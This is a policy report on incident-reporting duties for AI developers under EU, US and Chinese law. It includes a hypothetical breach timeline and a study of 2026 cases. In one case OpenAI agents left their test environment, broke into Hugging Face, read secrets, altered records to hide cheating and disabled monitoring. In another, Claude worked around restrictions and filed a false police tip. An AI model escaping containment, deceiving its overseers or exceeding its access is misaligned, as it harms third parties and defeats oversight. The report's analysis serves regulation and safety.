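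The guidance on reporting serious AI incidents is unfinished. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft on 26 September 2025, as described in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, comments closed on 7 November, and the final version was expected to apply from August 2026. As of late July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had still not published the final version, and several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems.

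Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent providers its first formal requests for information.

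### Cyber and privacy laws that may apply as well

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. These include a chatbot's phone app and the servers the app needs to work, but generally not a chatbot that people reach only through a web browser. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the maker must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. In both cases, the maker sends an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

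NIS2 sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and requires a final report within a month of the notification. It applies to companies in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. Training AI models is not a listed sector, but a developer that also rents out computing power would probably be covered. NIS2 is a directive, so national laws set the details, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

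The GDPR applies to far more companies. An organisation must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and it may supply the facts in stages. If the risk to individuals is high, it must tell them too. A developer that handles data on a business customer's behalf must instead tell that customer without undue delay, and the customer then has its own 72 hours to report the breach. One theft from a developer can therefore lead to hundreds of reports from customers such as banks, clinics and shops.

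The US Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the law's deadlines do not apply until a final rule from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final version to May 2026. Companies should check the rule's status before they put the 72-hour reporting deadline into an incident plan.

China's measures have the shortest deadlines in the table, and they require a further report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The thresholds exclude minor events. The measures apply to those who run networks in China or provide services through them, so a foreign developer that does not offer its model in China would normally have nothing to file.

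### The Commission's form for the most capable models

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items, the first seven of which belong in the initial report, as far as the provider knows them.

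The easiest field to complete is the model involved, which a company can usually identify on day two if it recorded which version was running. It can also describe its response so far, such as revoking a password or withdrawing a feature, and list the evidence it holds. The template also has a field for the provider's recommendations to the authorities. After a theft, the most useful recommendation might be to warn other developers about the attacker's method.

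Dates are harder, and the form accepts approximations. On day two a company may know when it noticed an intruder but not when the intruder got in. Early entries for harm and victims may also be wrong, because a first search may find 2,000 exposed accounts and a second one 40,000. The chain of events will often be incomplete. The provider has to record any missing information as missing, which is more useful to an investigator than a guess presented as a finding.

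The last two items can wait for a later report. One is a root cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The other covers related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The wording of the root cause item suits cases where a chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions better than it suits theft of the model's weights. In a theft, no output caused the incident, so the provider has to explain its security failure in a field that is mainly about the model.

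After the first report, a signatory sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report has to complete the root cause analysis and describe the corrective action. A good one would also show that the correction worked, for instance with a test in which the same attack fails. Neither the form nor the deadlines make it clear when a theft of model weights is "resolved", since the company cannot recover the stolen copy even after it fixes the flaw in its network.

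act legal also points out that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which the template lacks. The draft form for high-risk systems has one. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) also asks separately for the dates of the incident, its detection and the moment the company realised it was reportable. An authority can compare those dates and see where the time went.

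California requires much less. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to, so an early mistake could remain in the state's records.

### Keeping the evidence

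Much of the information a final report needs will disappear if nobody saves it on the first day. As described earlier, OpenAI by default deletes API logs after at most 30 days, and the final report may be due months later. The first task is therefore to suspend automatic deletion for the affected systems. For a theft, the company needs to keep:

- login records, including addresses and devices, for the stolen account and any account it touched
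- records of which files the intruder opened or copied, and how much data left the network
- the permissions in force at the time, before anyone corrects them
- alerts that fired, and alerts that staff dismissed
- the company's own messages and decisions, with times.

If the model itself caused the harm, the list has to include the prompts, outputs, tool actions, model version, system prompt and safeguard settings. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure from a description alone, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day.

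Repairing a system can destroy evidence of what caused an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids a provider to alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. A company under attack can't leave its systems exposed in the meantime, but it can copy the affected machines before changing them, which usually takes hours.

Signatories of the Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The GDPR still limits how long a company may hold personal data, so this requirement does not justify keeping every exposed conversation that long. A list of affected accounts and the categories of data exposed will often be enough. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that under the Code, signatories also have to follow media reports, research papers and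 incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents.

### A theft of credentials from hour 0 to the final report

A hypothetical large frontier developer has its European headquarters in Dublin and customers in California and New York. It has signed the Code of Practice, and people use its chatbot mainly through a phone app. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team confirms that someone used an engineer's stolen credentials to copy the conversations of 40,000 customers and about a third of a model's weights. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

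| When | What the company does | Which rule requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 (hour 0) | Revokes the credentials, copies the affected machines, suspends deletion | Good practice; every later report depends on it |
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 (hour 24) | Sends an early warning to Ireland's cyber response team | Cyber Resilience Act, if the theft is a severe incident for the app |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 (hour 72) | Sends the full notification to the response team and a breach report to the Irish data protection authority | Cyber Resilience Act; GDPR |
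| Saturday 6 March (day 5) | Has sent the first report to the AI Office, sensibly on Friday | Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach |
| Wednesday 31 March (day 30) | Has notified affected residents of California and New York, and New York's state agencies | State breach laws, if the conversations include types of data they cover |
| Friday 2 April | Sends the first four-weekly update to the AI Office | Code of Practice |
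| Sunday 4 April | Has sent the final report to the response team | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 15 April | Has sent California's attorney general a sample of the notice | State breach law, if it covers more than 500 Californians |
| Monday 19 April | Concludes that the incident is resolved | The company's own judgement |
| Friday 18 June | Has sent the final report to the AI Office | Code of Practice: 60 days after resolution |

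The company also has to tell affected Europeans without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Forty thousand people's chatbot conversations will almost certainly mention illnesses, debts and affairs, so the company should plan to write to them within the first few days. Waiting for the American 30-day deadline would be hard to defend. If some of the conversations belong to business customers, the company needs to tell those customers quickly too, because they have their own reports to file.

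State breach laws protect only listed kinds of information, such as a social security number, a medical record or a password, usually combined with a name. They may not cover a conversation in which an anonymous user confesses to an affair. Someone therefore has to search the stolen text before the company knows how many Americans it must notify, which is one reason the deadline is 30 days.

The calendar omits several laws that a reader might expect. SB 53 and New York's law do not require a report while the theft has injured nobody, and Illinois's law appears not to either. Article 73 does not apply because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. NIS2 would apply only if the company also worked in one of the listed sectors, and CIRCIA only if its final rule were in effect and covered the company. China's measures do not apply to a company with no service there. If the company's shares were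 traded in the United States, securities rules would also require a public filing within four business days of the company deciding that the theft was material to investors.

New facts can start new reporting deadlines. Suppose that on 12 April the company learns that the thief took the rest of the weights from another server, and that police have linked the model to a hospital attack that injured patients. The company could then no longer treat the incident as resolved on 19 April. New York would require a report by 15 April. California would require one by 27 April, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if more patients were in imminent danger. The company would also have to tell Illinois and give the AI Office an account of the harm to people's health.

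The calendar also shows that the law treats the stolen conversations and the stolen weights differently. The company has to give notice about the conversations in Ireland, California and New York, but the only mandatory report about the weights goes to the AI Office, even though misuse of the weights could do more damage. The five-day deadline for that report comes from a code that the company signed voluntarily.

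### Confidentiality and admissions of fault

An incident report sometimes describes a weakness that has not been fixed yet, so companies want to know who will read it. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets. These protections cover the report itself, so the incident can still become public if the company has to notify a large number of customers.

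Lawyers worry more about whether a report admits fault. According to the law firm act legal, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. A regulator could still ask why, for example, a report shows that an engineer's account had no second login step. The Commission's position also doesn't settle whether a claimant in a lawsuit could obtain the report.

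Some laws give firmer protection. German data protection law bars authorities from using a company's breach notification to fine that company unless it agrees. CIRCIA keeps reports out of evidence in court but lets claimants prove the same facts from other records. CIRCIA's approach looks better suited to AI incidents. If a report could be used directly against its author, the author would let lawyers remove anything useful, especially from the root cause analysis. But a careless developer could escape liability by reporting an incident if doing so brought immunity for the underlying conduct. Protecting only the report avoids both problems, though claimants would have to do more work to find the same facts.

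In addition to the fines in the table, the amended AI Act lets the AI Office impose daily penalties on providers of the AI systems it supervises if they refuse an inspection or ignore an information request that the Office has ordered by decision. Each day's penalty can reach 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

### One event, many forms

In the example, the company files with at least five sets of officials in under seven weeks, and each asks for slightly different information about the same incident. The first 72 hours are the hardest because the people who understand the intrusion are also trying to stop it. Repeated filing also creates mistakes and apparent inconsistencies. If the company reports 2,000 affected customers to the Irish data protection authority on Thursday and 40,000 to the AI Office on Friday, it may have to explain that the figure changed only because the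 count improved.

A few provisions already reduce duplicate reporting. Signatories of the Code may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Under Article 73, some providers that have equivalent duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as SB 53, and a developer could then comply with the federal rule instead. Congress has not passed such a rule for frontier models. New York's online breach form goes to the attorney general, the Department of State and the state police at the same time.

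Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report once, through a single platform built for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notification goes to the response team in the country where the company has its main establishment and, barring exceptional circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. The response team then shares it with its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold, but may delay doing so if spreading the details would create a security risk.

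In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, the financial sector's DORA and other laws. The AI Act was not among the laws it named, so the company in Dublin would still have filed separately with the AI Office. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people. It is in a separate bill from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026, and the existing rules apply until it passes.

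A single reporting website would save the most time if companies answered one shared set of questions, with extra ones for each law, instead of filling in five different forms. The website would also hold reports of unpatched vulnerabilities from thousands of companies, which would make it a valuable target for attackers. ENISA could reduce that risk by deleting technical details from the website once the right authority had received them.

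### Countries without a duty for AI incidents

Outside the EU, the United States and China, companies have few AI-specific reports to file. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. A year later, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that influence AI policy but host no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. It recorded rules provision by provision and counted confirmed gaps as findings.

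The working paper covers serious incident reporting, risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Others are in documents such as guidance and national strategies, so a government can address incident reporting without requiring any company to file a report.

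Schwab and colleagues found that existing reporting duties mostly run through channels built for other purposes and fall on companies already covered by those older rules, such as supervised firms and online platforms. If the stolen conversations in the example had included those of Brazilians, the company would have had to consider Brazil's data protection law, which normally allows three working days for a report. That duty concerns the people in the conversations and would give the authority no reason to ask about the missing weights.

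## Two incidents of 2026 followed from detection to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI later published a timestamped list of events, which developers' threat reports seldom include, so outsiders can check how monitoring and reporting worked.

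### From the first warning to the technical report

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
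| 5 July | After an outage, staff opened a security incident and found that agents had taken over an internal service | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | 4 before |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network | 8 after |
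| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | 46 after |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In May and June its staff saw the behaviour and let the work continue. In July they took the compromised service offline, fixed it and reported the flaw to the service's maker, then restarted the evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also lists a New York Times report that two employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier and been ignored.

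The monitoring tools therefore partly worked, but deciding what to do about an alert was the weaker step. This was probably because the agents were taking a hacking test, and staff who traced a suspicious scan to that test could easily have taken the scan for normal activity.

OpenAI's tools never raised an alarm about the intrusion into Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion ended and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack and published an account of it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

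The two sides in a later lawsuit describe the discovery differently. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the connection by recognising the credentials and finding an OpenAI address in its records. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on information from the victim.

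The response was also slow on the day of the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI disclosed its role one day after it made the connection, well within any of the deadlines described earlier. If all three had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, 25 July under the EU Code's five-day limit and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. These dates would be earlier if the periods started earlier.

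| Start of the period | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 11 July: the intrusion begins | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI makes the connection | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Only the report in the first row would have come before the harm. Due on 8 or 10 July, it would have reached an authority before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but only under a law that requires a report when an agent takes over its developer's own service. The authority could hardly have investigated in a day or two. The requirement might have been more useful inside OpenAI, because someone senior would have had to read the evidence and sign a description of it.

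OpenAI took nine days to discover its role and one day to announce it, so a shorter deadline that starts at discovery would have made no difference here. To get earlier reports, legislators would have to make companies look harder for incidents or include earlier events in the definition of an incident.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

California told reporters that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident support that view, because they require injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported either. Hugging Face lost credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, which is serious for the company but far from catastrophic. The third category, loss of control, describes the event best, but it also requires a death or injury.

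The fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, does not require an injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides it into three conditions and concludes that it is unclear whether the event met all of them.

The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's August report contains some evidence that they had, since the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the records changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A developer could argue that an automatic grader only marks a test and is not part of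 its "controls or monitoring". Arguing that the attempts failed would be a weaker defence, because SB 53 refers to using deceptive techniques, with no stated requirement that they succeed.

The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment, and to their knowledge nobody designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers back to the deception. It also avoids the odd result that a developer could escape the fourth limb by calling any internal run an evaluation.

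Either way, the exclusion applies only to the fourth limb. If the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had been injured, the third limb could have required a report even though the incident began in a test.

The last condition, that the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential harm, and that an event with limited costs and no injuries is far from mass casualties. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a risk of very large-scale harm, and OpenAI could defend a judgement that the event did not meet the condition.

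Covino and colleagues think the event was probably below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law was in force at the time.

The brief report that SB 53 requires would have given the state little information anyway. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it told those affected. OpenAI answered all three questions in its 38-page technical report, which SB 53 did not require. But OpenAI chose what to include and when to publish. According to the AI Incident Database, outside researchers published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September, and OpenAI replied that the reconstruction was consistent with activity it was already investigating.

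### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act provides more grounds for enforcement than California's reporting law. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks and protect their models, so the Commission could find a breach even if the event was not a reportable incident. The dispute is over whether the Act applies to testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

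Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the labs' testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That requirement would lose much of its meaning if the exemption covered everything a developer did before release.

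The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission is unlikely to be able to rely on that exception. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside one.

The answer may differ between the two models involved. The lawyers' argument is strongest for the internal research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI never intended to release it. An exemption for work before release would fit the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, poorly if it was already on sale in the EU. The lawyers' reading is also awkward because it would let a developer keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no EU obligations for it.

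The inquiry has moved slowly. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

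In a formal case, OpenAI could also object that the intrusion took place before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

### From a subpoena to a lawsuit in California

US states have relied on older laws. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states with similar demands. The Pennsylvania statement says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI's report describes the main model as an internal prototype. The difference matters because many product and AI laws apply only once a company has put something on the market.

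California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. He also served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the security risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that its tests were secure. He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*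 (2026).

Neither claim requires him to show that anyone was injured, so he can sue over an event that fell below SB 53's threshold. But he has to prove the allegations in court, months or years after the event. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define loss of control, so some of these cases may have been trivial. The state learned the total through its investigation, because no law had required OpenAI to report each case.

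The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The company's August report supports part of that defence, since few companies publish so much about their own failure. But the state can't tell from a full account of one incident whether the others were similar, and the two sides disagree mainly about the others.

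### What OpenAI changed

One of OpenAI's most informative kinds of monitoring uses software to check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get round security. Before the intrusion, OpenAI used it mainly on its own staff's use of coding agents. It has since extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The July evaluation had also run without the filters that OpenAI applies to customers' requests, because they would have hidden how well the models could hack.

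OpenAI has also changed what staff do with an alert. The system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If a similar rule had applied to the 19 July alert, staff would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

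The rule addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than the extra monitoring does. On that day, staff investigated an alert, found a genuine cause and let the evaluation run. Under the new rule, they have to show that an alert was a false alarm, not just that it came from a test. How much the rule disrupts work will depend on how many alerts are false. If false alarms forced staff to stop expensive experiments several times a day, they would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or make the monitors less sensitive.

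A third change is a plan for escalating incidents by severity. It is meant to define which behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents bypassing another company's security or coordinating without permission. It will also name the teams involved and specify who may stop an experiment or notify an affected company. In August OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan, as well as a tool to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

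OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team by early on 10 July at the latest, more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate afterwards, when its researchers knew what the agents had done and had improved their searches for exactly that behaviour, which makes the test easier than detecting something new. As with defences against prompt injection, success against a known attack is weak evidence of success against the next one. The estimate also covers only the alert to staff, not their response, and staff had already received a relevant alert a fortnight before the breach.

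In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' summary of the lawsuit. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Monitoring that an agent can switch off needs a second check that the agent cannot reach. OpenAI accepts this principle for network security in its report, and now uses several independent controls there.

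### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's case did far less damage but took longer to come to light. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

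In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and no harm is known to have followed. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Their complaint is reasonable even though the tip did little harm. A false tip about a murder could send detectives to an innocent person or take time from a real lead, and the police can't correct the record if they don't know that a model wrote the tip. Anthropic could judge the impact minimal only once it knew that nobody had acted on the tip.

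No AI reporting law discussed here clearly required Anthropic to report the incident. Nobody was injured, no weights were stolen, and SB 53 covers deception only when it is aimed at the developer, which an invented tip to the police is not. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Even if a 15-day deadline had applied, it would have started at discovery, so Anthropic could still have met it after missing the tip for weeks.

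The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not require the developer to warn the organisation affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, which let the two companies compare evidence. A short rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any outside system that their model has used without permission would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a report to a regulator. It would also be easy to follow, because the developer usually knows which site its model visited.

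Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents such mistakes more reliably than monitoring does, but only if the barrier holds, and OpenAI's did not. But a model tested on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, so the company may learn less before release.

### Developers that have disclosed nothing

OpenAI's case shows that a well-funded developer can receive several warnings and still let an evaluation run, and that the victim may find an intrusion before the developer does. Anthropic's case shows that an unintended action can go unreported for two months when it causes no visible damage. The two cases don't show how often such incidents happen, because the public knows about them through the companies' decisions to disclose them and, in OpenAI's case, because the victim, Hugging Face, had the skill to investigate.

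Other developers' silence does not show that their models stayed contained. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure, and warned that this did not mean others had had none. By 26 August, Meta had also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, Sabin reported.

A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or chosen not to disclose them. Poor monitoring also lowers the count, so OpenAI's 80 losses of control are no reason to rank it below a company that has published no figure. A fair comparison would need every developer to count the same kinds of event, state how much testing it did and explain how it looked for them.

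The present rules also give companies a reason to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't, and Bonta's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident secret once Hugging Face had published, but a developer whose model enters a system unnoticed can choose not to disclose it.

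## What authorities do with the reports

Developers have less reason to disclose an incident if they expect nothing useful to come of it. An authority that receives a report has to log it, judge its urgency, ask for missing facts, warn others at risk, find the cause, get the fault corrected and publish the lessons. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under SB 53, has legal powers for only some of these steps. The EU's AI Office has powers for most of them, but could not enforce them until August 2026.

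| Step | Cal OES, under SB 53 | EU AI Office, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Runs a confidential portal for developers and the public | Receives reports from providers |
| Triage | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's | Sets its own priorities |
| Requests for more information | No power to compel answers | Can demand documents and information, and fine a provider that refuses |
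| Warnings | May pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies | Can inform national authorities, within confidentiality rules |
| Investigation | None; the attorney general can investigate | Can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so |
| Correction | None; the attorney general can seek penalties | Can ask for safeguards or a withdrawal from the market, backed by fines |
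| Lessons | Must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027 | No fixed duty to publish a summary |

### Intake and triage in California

Developers and members of the public file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Normally every three months, large developers also use it to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's cybersecurity centre runs the portal, so a report about an escaped AI agent reaches people who also deal with ordinary cyberattacks on water systems.

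SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's. This discretion is sensible because the portal will attract minor complaints, but a company in Hugging Face's position could file a detailed report with no assurance that anyone would read it.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold, but he didn't say how many reports there were. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), also shows that the state was still writing its standard procedures seven months after the law took effect. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether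 anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state has received no reports or is keeping them confidential.

The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 1,914 positions for Cal OES in 2026-27, about a third of them in grants and special programmes. The total is a poor guide to the office's AI staffing, because the office mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Under the present threshold, a few people could read every AI report if they understood how developers train and test models.

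Such people are in demand. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that one of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The Carnegie report lists triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too soon, and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves developers to design their own safeguards and disclose how well these work, and relies on government bodies to check the claims.

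If the aim is to gather evidence, authorities can't triage reports by urgency alone. An agent that disables its own monitoring without harming anyone may not need an emergency response, but legislators could learn more from it than from a familiar kind of attack with several victims. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to grade the severity of AI incidents, so Cal OES has to devise one.

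A reviewer could first ask whether the danger is continuing, and then whether other developers' models or customers have the same weakness. The reviewer could then compare the report with the developer's latest quarterly summary. If a developer had judged its containment sound in June and reported an escape in July, the state would know which part of the assessment to question.

### Questions, warnings and investigations

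Cal OES can ask the developer that question, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer. The Carnegie report's word "verify" therefore overstates what Cal OES can do alone. The attorney general can issue subpoenas and has issued them to OpenAI. But he uses them to build a case, and a company that expects a lawsuit will answer through its lawyers.

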